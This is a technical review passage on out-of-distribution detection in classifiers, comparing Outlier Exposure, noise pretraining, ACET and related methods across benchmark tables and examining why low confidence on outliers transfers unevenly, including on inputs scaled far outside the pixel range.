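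In one case, training on blurred noise made a classifier much worse at rejecting unblurred noise. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested a Bayesian CIFAR-10 classifier that learns a probability distribution for each weight in its last layer. Without any outliers in training, it accepted 13.8% of the unblurred noise images. After training on blurred noise, it accepted all of them, both with an extra class and with a version of the Outlier Exposure penalty. The same two networks accepted 11.1% and 9.7% of house numbers, down from 33.5%, so a test on house numbers alone would have suggested that the training worked.

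### Noise before the labelled data

In a more recent method, Cheon and Paik (2024, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*) first train a network on Gaussian noise images with random class labels, then train it on real data in the usual way. They draw new images and labels at every step of the noise training, so the network can't learn any connection between them.

If the loss is cross-entropy, this first stage is a form of low-confidence training. When every label is equally likely, the average loss on a noise image equals the Outlier Exposure penalty. The timing differs from Outlier Exposure, because nothing keeps confidence on noise low once training on real data begins.

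Cheon and Paik trained fully connected networks of two to six layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, first on noise and then on subsets of CIFAR-10. Before any training, the networks were overconfident and favoured particular classes. After training on noise alone, their confidence on real images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN was close to 0.10. At that point, they had not yet been trained to make confident predictions on any input.

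The more relevant test came after training on CIFAR-10. The networks that began with noise had lower average confidence on house numbers than the others, and their confidence better separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. But house numbers were the only unseen family tested, and blurred noise had already worked well on them for CIFAR-10 classifiers, so the result doesn't show whether the method also lowers confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures or classrooms.

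Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks were simple and their networks small, but are confident that the results will carry over to larger models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study online on April 9, 2026, according to *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), a press release from their university, KAIST.

### Synthetic outliers that resemble the data

Other recent work tries to make synthetic outliers resemble the labelled data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) states that outliers at the edge of the data are the most effective for training, and generates photorealistic images for this purpose. Training on them improved detection for an ImageNet classifier. This fits the weak results of noise-trained classifiers on photographs similar to the labelled ones. A photograph just outside the classes shares most of its features with the labelled images,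 so penalizing confidence on it forces the network to find the features that differ.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning* (2026) tests whether training on realistic outliers generalises to objects absent from training. An image generator adds unfamiliar objects from 90 classes to the training images, and 20 of those classes also occur in the test sets. When the researchers removed these 20 classes from training, performance fell overall. They attribute this to the smaller variety of outliers, not to the loss of matching objects, and conclude that the method generalises to unseen objects.

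## Classifiers trained on real images as outliers, tested on other families

Photographs have edges, surfaces and shadows that blurred noise lacks, so a classifier that learns low confidence on photographs might also have low confidence on more kinds of unfamiliar images than one trained on noise. Whether it does depends on which photographs the developer picks and what the classifier has to recognise. Lee and colleagues ran an early test using two image collections that swapped roles.

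### House numbers and photographs in swapped roles

One 13-layer convolutional network learned to classify SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as training outliers. A second 13-layer network was trained with the two datasets swapped. The table gives the share of outliers that each network rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of its own test images, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Tested on | Ordinary training | Low-confidence training |
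|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (used in training) | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (used in training) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The house-number classifier learned to reject almost all outliers, including three families not used in its training. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers, but it became slightly worse at rejecting photographs and still accepted almost all the noise.

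Lee and colleagues attribute this to house numbers not covering the other families. House numbers all show digits, so a CIFAR-10 network can satisfy the penalty by lowering its confidence whenever it detects a digit's strokes, which photographs of scenes rarely contain. CIFAR-10 photographs are more varied and share most of the features that distinguish Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs from house numbers.

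The labelled task probably matters too, as it seemed to when Hein and colleagues trained on noise. A classifier that responds to little besides digits would reject Gaussian noise, as Lee and colleagues' SVHN network did, even though its training outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like noise. Lee and colleagues changed the labelled data and the outliers together, so we can't tell from their test how much each contributes.

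The CIFAR-10 network was also a poor detector under ordinary training. Its AUROC was 39.6% on Tiny ImageNet and 10.2% on Gaussian noise. Values below 50% mean that it was usually more confident on the outliers than on its own test images. It classified only 80% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and a better network might have learned more from the same outliers.

The outlier collections used for testing were not entirely unseen. Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each one to choose the penalty weight β, the batch size and the learning rate, and they reported each method's best test result. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this adapts a network to the outliers it will be tested on. Such tuning could make the SVHN results look better than they should, but it can't explain a failure. β could be zero, which is ordinary training, so tuning on Tiny ImageNet should have prevented the fall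 from 13.6% to 9.9%. Lee and colleagues may therefore have chosen the CIFAR-10 network's settings using SVHN alone.

A CIFAR-10 network trained with Lee and colleagues' generator, which produces outliers near the edge of the labelled data, rejected 39.1% of LSUN scenes, compared with 10.5% after training on house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues then ran the published code with its default settings and tested a single network on every family. The generator raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training the same network on a large collection of real images raised it to 97.2%.

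### A large and varied collection

Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In their main experiments, published in 2018, they trained a wide residual network normally and then continued for ten epochs with the outlier penalty. They chose the penalty's weight using uniform noise and distorted versions of the labelled images, such as pictures cut into 16 tiles and shuffled, so the test families did not influence the settings.

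The table shows the FPR95, which here is the share of the classifier's own test images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. Lower is better, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Tested on | CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-10 classifier, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-100 classifier, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
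| Gaussian noise | 14.4% | 0.7% | 54.3% | 12.1% |
| Rademacher noise (each value −1 or 1) | 47.6% | 0.5% | 39.0% | 17.1% |
| computer-generated blobs | 16.2% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 12.1% |
| Textures | 42.8% | 12.2% | 71.5% | 54.4% |
| SVHN house numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% | 69.3% | 42.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 47.5% | 17.3% | 70.4% | 49.8% |
| LSUN scenes | 38.7% | 12.1% | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| the other CIFAR dataset | 43.5% | 28.0% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
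| average | 34.9% | 9.5% | 62.7% | 38.5% |

The penalty reduced false alarms on all eight families for both classifiers, so low confidence spread beyond the training outliers. The three computer-generated families improved the most, which makes the overall averages better than the results on real images. On the five families of real images, the average false-alarm rate fell from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100.

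A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers again detected outliers from other families almost perfectly. Its average FPR95 over nine families fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. Among those families, FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested five image classifiers on 41 pairs of classifier and family in all, and the AUROC rose in every pair. In three of them, however, the rise was small even though there was plenty of room to improve:

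| Classifier | Source of training outliers | Tested on | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 69 scene types absent from Places365 | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | Rademacher noise | 62.0% | 65.1% |

ImageNet-22K is a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. For two of the classifiers, the test family closely resembles the labelled data. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has classes for cars and trucks, so confidently labelling a CIFAR-10 truck "pickup truck" is only a small mistake. Likewise, an unfamiliar type of room has much more in common with the rooms in Places365 than with most of the objects in ImageNet-22K.

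The same Tiny ImageNet classifier learned to detect computer-generated blobs perfectly, with AUROC rising from 48.2% to 100%, but this success did not carry over to Rademacher noise. Resemblance can't explain the result on the noise, which looks like neither the labelled images nor the training outliers.

Part of the difficulty comes from the score. A classifier with 200 classes can spread its probability over many of them and still give one a little more than the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues tried scoring images by the training penalty, which compares all the probabilities with an even split. On Gaussian noise, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's AUROC was 76.5% with the highest probability as the score and 97.1% with the penalty. The network had learned to treat the noise differently, but its highest probability reflected little of this.

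Training and test outliers can still show the same subjects after shared images are removed. 80 Million Tiny Images comes from web searches, so it most likely contains classrooms, fabrics, streets and perhaps house numbers. ImageNet-22K probably contains similar material. Some of the improvement on "unseen" scenes and textures could therefore come from training on other pictures of the same things. This objection applies less to the results on noise, blobs and emojis, but a photograph classifier is also less likely to receive those inputs.

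### How many outliers, and how varied

To test the effect of variety, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when a detector catches most outliers with few false alarms. Their tests had one outlier for every five ordinary images, so random guessing would score about 17%. The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Adding classes beyond 50 barely helped.

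CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the number of images probably grew along with the number of classes. Two other results better separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Cutting the training outliers to 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images made almost no difference to detection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but when Hendrycks and colleagues used it as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection was hardly better than with ordinary training.

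*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) found that far fewer outliers can be enough for a simpler task. The researchers treated one CIFAR-10 class, such as ships, as normal, trained a network to tell its images from random web images, and then tested whether the network could tell ships from the other nine classes. This is closer to training an extra class than to low-confidence training, because the network has one output for "normal" and never learns to split its probability evenly across classes.

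A classifier trained with the full collection of outliers reached an average AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes. The best earlier method without outliers had reached 91.6% on the ImageNet classes, and the classifier exceeded that with only about 256 random images as outliers. Because so few images can't come close to representing everything that isn't a ship, a network trained to recognize ships must have learned features that also distinguish them from subjects missing from the 256 images.

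The choice of images matters more when there are fewer of them. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the single outlier image that gave the best or worst result for each class. One kind of network they used pulls normal images towards one point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. On CIFAR-10, this network's average AUROC was 77.7% with the best image for each class and 43.3% with the worst, which is worse than guessing. The search used the test results, so a developer could not pick the best image in advance.

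Both kinds of network needed more outliers to do well when the normal images were more varied. Liznerski and colleagues found this when they reversed the task, so that nine CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the tenth was the anomaly. A classifier with ten or a hundred labelled classes resembles this harder case, so the figure of 256 images probably does not apply to it.

Random photographs were of little use as outliers for detecting subtle defects. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods, the anomalies are flaws such as damage to a screw. Even with all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, the classifier had an AUROC of 66%, while the best specialised method reached about 99%. Adding outliers made almost no difference. A network can distinguish a screw from a cat without using the details of the thread, so training on pictures of cats does not help it recognise a damaged thread.

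### Sentences as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied Outlier Exposure to small text classifiers, with sentences from Wikipedia as training outliers and ten other sources of text as test families. When the detector was set to catch 90% of the test outliers, the false-alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and from 43.5% to 0.8% for a classifier of questions. For a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive or negative, it fell from about 75% to between 25% and 27%. The film-review classifier's AUROC was nearly the same with Project Gutenberg books as training outliers (90.1%) as with Wikipedia (89.3%).

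The film-review results are less clearly a success than they look, because two of the test families also consist of reviews, IMDB of films and Yelp of restaurants. These can be positive or negative, so a good classifier should often be confident about them. After Outlier Exposure, the detector's AUROC for telling IMDB reviews apart from the classifier's own test reviews rose from 54.3% to 85.9%. A developer who wants a classifier that works on any film review would consider this change harmful.

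### Near and far families in a shared benchmark

Later papers often use OpenOOD, a benchmark that fixes the datasets, training outliers and procedure so that results are comparable. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used version 1.5. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training outliers were images from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the labelled classes nor the test families. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, they were images from the other 800 classes of the standard 1,000-class set.

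OpenOOD divides the test families into near and far. The far families contain different kinds of pictures, with pixel values in the normal range. For CIFAR-10, the near families are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far families are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

Wan and colleagues also propose a change to Outlier Exposure, which pushes a CIFAR-10 classifier to give a school bus the same probability of being a cat as of being a truck. They argue that this throws away useful information. Their method, AOE, divides the network's logits for each outlier by a temperature above 1, applies softmax and uses the result as the training target. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 2, for example, the target probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with the network's own 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The temperature is learned, and another term in the loss pushes the targets towards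 equal probabilities.

The table shows the share of outliers that each network accepts when it accepts 95% of its own test images, so lower is better. The extra-class method is called OCL. T2FNorm normalises the network's features during training and uses no outliers.

| Labelled data | Test families | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | Extra class | AOE | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 17.4% | 26.5% |
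| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.5% | 30.1% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 51.1% | 46.1% | 51.3% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 55.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 34.3% | 33.1% | 25.3% |

Outlier Exposure still helps a lot on CIFAR-10 but has almost no effect on the 200-class ImageNet classifier. On the far ImageNet families, its AUROC was 88.2%, compared with 90.1% for the ordinary network. T2FNorm did better on those families than any method that trained on outliers. Wan and colleagues conclude that outlier-trained methods generally perform better, which is true of their CIFAR results and the near ImageNet families but not the far ones.

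The gains for CIFAR-100 are much larger on near families than on far ones, the opposite of what one might expect. This is probably because one of the two near families, Tiny ImageNet, comes from the same source as the training outliers. Suppose both near families started at the average acceptance rate of 54.8%, and the rate for CIFAR-10 did not improve, as Hendrycks and colleagues found with other outliers. The rate for Tiny ImageNet would then have to fall to about 7% to bring the average down to 30.7%. Tiny ImageNet and the training outliers share no classes, but similar photography, cropping and shrinking could explain such a drop.

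The far results also depend strongly on the network architecture. Among CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with Outlier Exposure, a ResNet-18 accepted 54.8% of far outliers, a DenseNet 52.3% and a wide residual network 36.3%. On near families, all three accepted between 30% and 32%. Tests on a single architecture could therefore make the same training outliers look nearly useless or fairly good on far families.

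Chance accounts for some of the smaller differences. Wan and colleagues labeled each outlier with a random class. If the labels change at every step, the average loss equals the Outlier Exposure penalty, apart from a constant. Yet on CIFAR-100, the share of far outliers accepted was 51.2% with random labels and 54.8% with Outlier Exposure, and on CIFAR-10 it was 15.5% and 13.1%. A difference of two to four points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. AOE's improvement of almost nine points on the far families for CIFAR-100 is more convincing, but it shrinks to about one point with the wide residual network.

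The benchmark also lets us compare an even split with an extra class as the target for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that classifiers with an extra class did worse than ordinary classifiers with Outlier Exposure. In the benchmark's newer results, the extra class is slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and slightly better or equal elsewhere. The two designs also performed similarly on house numbers in Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, which used noise as outliers. On ordinary images, the choice between them seems to matter less than the choice of outliers.

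### Damage to recognition

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a similar experiment with a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and the same 597 ImageNet classes as outliers, averaged over three training runs. Detection improved on most of six families with unfamiliar subjects, but not on MNIST. The paper attributes the MNIST result to handwritten digits being too different from photographs.

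In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the OpenOOD average over four far families for CIFAR-10 fell by 18.6 points. MNIST is one of those families. If it did not improve there either, the other three must have improved by about 25 points on average. The overall average can therefore improve a lot even if one family does not.

The drop of over 10% in accuracy on shifted inputs after Outlier Exposure comes from the same experiment. The shifted inputs were unfamiliar pictures of the network's own classes: images from the STL-10 and CINIC-10 collections, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise.

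One possible cause is that STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. A network that learns to recognise outliers partly by the look of shrunken ImageNet pictures would also become unsure about a shrunken ImageNet picture of a ship. When the logits are nearly equal, a small change in the image can put the wrong class on top. This does not explain the losses on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which do not come from ImageNet. Those losses may occur because the penalty makes the network rely on finer details that fog and blur destroy, but the experiment doesn't test this.

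The paper reports that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images also fell significantly, but other studies found smaller losses or a gain. Wan and colleagues found a fall from 95.1% to 94.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the error rose from 5.16% to 5.27% when they added the outliers at the end of training, and fell to 4.26% when they used outliers from the start. The difference may come from the outliers, since Hendrycks and colleagues had a much larger collection. The smaller losses don't rule out a large loss on shifted images, which can't be measured with test images from the same source as the training data.

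### Object classes held out of training

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer* tests more directly whether training outliers have to include the objects that appear later. The 90 kinds of object painted into its training images came from a chatbot's list of things that would be unusual in a street. The researchers trained object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, with an extra class for the painted objects.

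One experiment removed the 20 kinds of object that also occur in the test photographs, and a control removed 20 kinds that do not, such as lamps and printers. Each removal cut the number of painted objects by about 18%. The figures are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places the boxes accurately and raises few false alarms.

| Detector | Test set | All 90 kinds | 20 matching kinds removed | 20 other kinds removed |
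|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | RoadObstacle | 48.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| DINO-DETR | RoadAnomaly | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| DINO-DETR | LostAndFound | 32.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO | RoadAnomaly | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Grounding DINO | LostAndFound | 29.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

For DINO-DETR, removing the matching kinds lowered performance by at most 1.1 points more than removing the others did. For Grounding DINO, removing the others lowered it more. This supports the researchers' conclusion that variety matters more than having the right objects in training, although they report no repeated runs, so differences of a point could be due to chance.

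The held-out objects were not entirely new to the detectors, however. DINO-DETR started from weights trained on COCO, a large collection of images of everyday objects, and Grounding DINO already links pictures to words. Without any painted objects in training, DINO-DETR scored only 12.0, 2.4 and 5.2 on the three test sets, so most of its performance came from training on the outliers, but that training may have drawn on features the detector already had. An extra class is also easier to learn than an even split of probabilities. The training outliers and the test objects were all things that do not belong on a road.

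### Ranking, confidence and short lists of families

Nearly all these results measure ranking, so the networks may still be fairly confident on outliers that they reject. Lee and colleagues did plot confidence, and a small house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers had low confidence on Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and synthetic images too. Wan and colleagues show the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN and MNIST. Some outliers received high confidence after Outlier Exposure, and fewer did after AOE, even though AOE does not aim for equal class probabilities on each outlier.

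Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration, the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers and counted every answer on an outlier as wrong, so a calibrated classifier would need a confidence near zero on outliers. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7 to 8.2 for CIFAR-100. The networks thus became less confident on outliers as well as ranking them better. However, Hendrycks and colleagues give only one figure per classifier, so their results don't show whether the network stayed confident on a particular family.

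The lists of test families are also short. If a classifier handles eight families picked at random from all those it will ever encounter, it could still fail on up to 31% of all families, at the usual 95% level of confidence. In practice, researchers pick collections that are easy to download and reuse them in paper after paper, so even this loose bound does not apply. Success on ordinary images also gives no assurance about scaled inputs, which the next section covers.

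### Which resemblance predicts transfer

Training outliers can resemble the labelled data or the outliers that the classifier later receives. Developers can check only their resemblance to the labelled data in advance, which is one reason Lee and colleagues wanted outliers close to that data.

Outliers close to the training data can help detection. Hendrycks and colleagues found that making Wikipedia sentences look more like the labelled text improved detection significantly. Without this change, the network could pick out the outliers by superficial cues. Giving more weight to difficult images also improved detection of the hardest families, but made detection of noise slightly worse.

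Choosing training outliers close to the data does not guarantee that they help. CIFAR-10 images are about as close to CIFAR-100 as outliers can be, but they hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier when used as training outliers. In Liznerski and colleagues' experiments with a single outlier image, the images that worked worst tended to have colours similar to those of the normal images.

The training outliers' resemblance to the test outliers predicts the results better. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers learned low confidence only on house numbers, and training on pictures from 597 ImageNet classes seems to have helped most on another set of ImageNet pictures. But resemblance isn't strictly necessary, since a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers learned to reject emojis and noise.

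Low confidence seems to carry over when the new family looks more like the training outliers than like the labelled data, and this comparison fits more of the cases. Unfamiliar scenes look more like the labelled scenes in Places365 than like the outlier objects in ImageNet-22K, and detection barely improved. Tiny ImageNet photographs look more like the labelled CIFAR-10 images than like the house numbers used as outliers, and detection got worse. When the new family looks like neither, as with MNIST digits or random noise for a photograph classifier, the results are mixed.

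Only *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this comparison with graded similarities, and on a very small scale. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class. The classifier correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers used a language model to measure similarity between class names, so the measure reflects meaning more than appearance.

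Another experiment in the same paper suggests why transfer is so uneven. The researchers took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and found the 32 directions in its feature space that best separated ImageNet from one outlier collection. Using only those directions improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of Textures and of plant and animal photographs. If different families differ from the in-distribution data in different features, training on one family won't necessarily strengthen the features that reveal another.

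The evidence for the comparative rule is therefore moderate at best. Apart from the small experiment with keyboards and porcupines, it comes from tables in which the labelled task, the variety of the outliers and the network often change together. None of these studies varied how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers while keeping their resemblance to the labelled data fixed.

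## Measured confidence on inputs scaled far outside the data range

Every image in the last section had pixel values in the normal range. The theorem predicts that a ReLU network will have nearly 100% confidence in its prediction for almost any input multiplied by a large enough number, but it doesn't give that number. Low-confidence training could still be useful far from the data if it made the number too large for any real input to reach.

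### Scaling noise until the network is certain

Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by a factor α and searched for the smallest α at which a network was 99.9% confident. They compared ordinary networks with ACET networks, which had learned low confidence on altered noise. The table gives the median α over 10,000 noise images. In a related test, they clipped the scaled images to the range from 0 to 1 and counted how many received confidence above 95%.

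| Trained on | Scale for 99.9% confidence, ordinary | Scale for 99.9% confidence, ACET | Clipped images above 95% confidence, ordinary | Clipped images above 95% confidence, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks needed very little scaling to become highly confident. ACET multiplied the required scale by 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and by slightly less than 2 on SVHN. It made no difference on CIFAR-100, although Hein and colleagues write that ACET networks need a significantly higher scale than ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that even training aimed at high confidence far from the data can't prevent it.

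Applying the formula for the scale at which the network reaches certainty to these figures gives estimates of g, the rate at which the winning class's lead grows. If c = 0, g is 9.10 divided by the scale with ten classes and 11.5 divided by the scale with a hundred. ACET lowered g from about 1.1 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.32 to 0.18 on SVHN, but g stayed at about 1.2 on CIFAR-100. These are rough averages, since a ray may not yet have entered its outer region at such small scales.

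For the MNIST network, the rate fell from about 6 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, the winning class's lead would barely grow between α = 0 and α = 1. Networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, about 40 million times the growth in the lead. On noise of ordinary size, the network's output would therefore be practically constant along the ray.

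The outer region could be exactly flat, with rounding errors producing the eventual certainty. Rounding errors grow in proportion to the numbers in the calculation. In double precision, which stores about 16 digits, they could create a lead of 9 between α = 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, depending on how many errors add up. The measured scale falls in that range, so if the calculation used double precision, it may reflect only rounding error. In single precision, such errors would have appeared by about α = 10⁸, so the tiny slope would have to be real, perhaps because nearly all units switch off and the few that remain have very small weights. Weight decay can produce such weights by shrinking those that no longer help reduce the loss.

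Either way, along the rays that Hein and colleagues tested, the MNIST network came very close to the flat outer region that the theorem's condition excludes. These rays cover few directions. The values in uniform noise are all positive and average 0.5, so every noise image points about 30 degrees away from a plain white image. Two noise images are about 41 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in this many dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. The 10,000 trials therefore mostly measure the effect of making a speckled image brighter.

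### Scaled noise clipped back to valid pixel values

The clipped images are valid inputs, similar to badly overexposed photographs. Clipping turns every value above 1/α into 1, which affects a third of the values at α = 1.5 and about 96% at α = 28.1. Hein and colleagues appear to have clipped each image at the scale they had found for it. If so, the ordinary and ACET networks usually received different images. For the ACET network on MNIST, a scale of 3 × 10¹⁵ turns practically every value into 1, so most of the trials used the same white square, and the 0.0% for this network mostly reflects its output on that single image.

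CIFAR-100 allows a fairer comparison because the median scale was 9.9 for both networks. When the images were clipped to valid pixel values, the ordinary network was more than 95% confident on 99.8% of them, and the ACET network on none. Without clipping, the ACET network became certain about the same noise at the same median scale as the ordinary one, so its protection held only within the valid pixel range.

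Protection can also fail on valid images, as it did for the SVHN network. After ACET, the network's mean confidence on altered noise near the training noise was 0.101, almost the minimum. Yet it gave more than 95% confidence to half of the clipped images, which were nearly white with a few darker specks. These images lie much further than 0.3 per pixel from typical training noise.

### Mean confidence at a scale of 2,000

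Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, scaled 2,000 uniform noise images by a factor of 2,000 and measured each network's mean confidence on them.

| Trained on | Ordinary | ACET | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 17.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

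The networks trained with Outlier Exposure had very low confidence on ordinary images from other datasets. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 10.8% on house numbers and 10.4% on LSUN scenes, barely above the minimum of 10%. But on noise scaled far outside the pixel range, its confidence was 99.1%.

Temperature scaling didn't help either. After Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the temperature of the ordinary networks on validation images, the networks' mean confidence on the scaled noise was still between 98.4% and 100%.

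In each study, one of the four ACET networks kept low confidence on scaled inputs, but it was a different network each time. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, the MNIST network's confidence stayed low, while the SVHN network was certain by a scale of about 50. In the later experiment, the SVHN network had low confidence at a scale of 2,000 and the MNIST network was certain. That MNIST network had still learned low confidence inside the pixel range, where its mean confidence on altered noise was only 10.0%. The details of training probably differed between the studies, so the later one isn't an exact replication. Still, the reversal suggests that ACET's effect far from the data depends on chance or on minor choices in training.

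Results within the pixel range vary too. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained ACET and found that it sometimes gave almost no protection against small changes to outliers. They list both ACET and Outlier Exposure as having no guarantee against certainty far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and colleagues state in their 2021 paper on infinite-feature extensions that the original paper's method "does not work for large α".

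The same happens in two dimensions, even when the outliers fill the area around the data. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network with Outlier Exposure, using outliers drawn uniformly from the square [−6, 6]². Its confidence was reasonable near the data but high farther away. Lee and colleagues had good results when they filled a square with outliers, but their map may not have extended far enough to show the rise in confidence.

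### Scaled noise and random directions

Rashid and colleagues tested more training methods and a second kind of far-away input. In one test they multiplied uniform noise by 10,000, and in the other they moved a noise image 10,000 units in a random direction.

A scaled colour image lies about 320,000 units from the origin, roughly 32 times as far as one moved in a random direction. All its values are positive, so it is a very bright image. Moving a colour image in a random direction changes each value by about 180 on average and makes about half of the values negative. For a greyscale image in the MNIST format, the typical change is about 360.

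All the methods except ordinary training use real images as outliers. DOE, a variant of Outlier Exposure, slightly changes the network's weights during training to imitate worst-case outliers. Energy fine-tuning uses a different score, which the next paragraphs explain. DOE and energy fine-tuning start from an ordinarily trained network and train it for ten more epochs, while the others train from scratch. The table shows the FPR95, here the share of far-away inputs that a network accepts when it accepts 95% of its own test images. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with the spread shown where it exceeds one point.

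| Classifier | Test | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | Extra class | DOE | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | scaled | 100.0% | 56.6 ± 19.6% | 0.0% | 56.8 ± 18.1% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | random direction | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | scaled | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5 ± 22.5% | 99.6% | 38.4 ± 8.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | random direction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.6 ± 8.8% |
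| SVHN | scaled | 99.4% | 99.4% | 80.0 ± 20.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | random direction | 92.8% or 99.8% | 85.4 ± 7.6% | 80.0 ± 20.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | scaled | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0 ± 20.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | random direction | 99.7% | 100.0% | 40.0 ± 24.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | scaled | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0 ± 20.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | random direction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0 ± 20.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

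Rashid and colleagues report 99.8% for the ordinary SVHN network in random directions in their main results, but 92.8% in their full results. The same experiments include two designs meant to reject far-away inputs, PreLoad and a Gaussian mixture fitted to the network's features, and neither accepted any.

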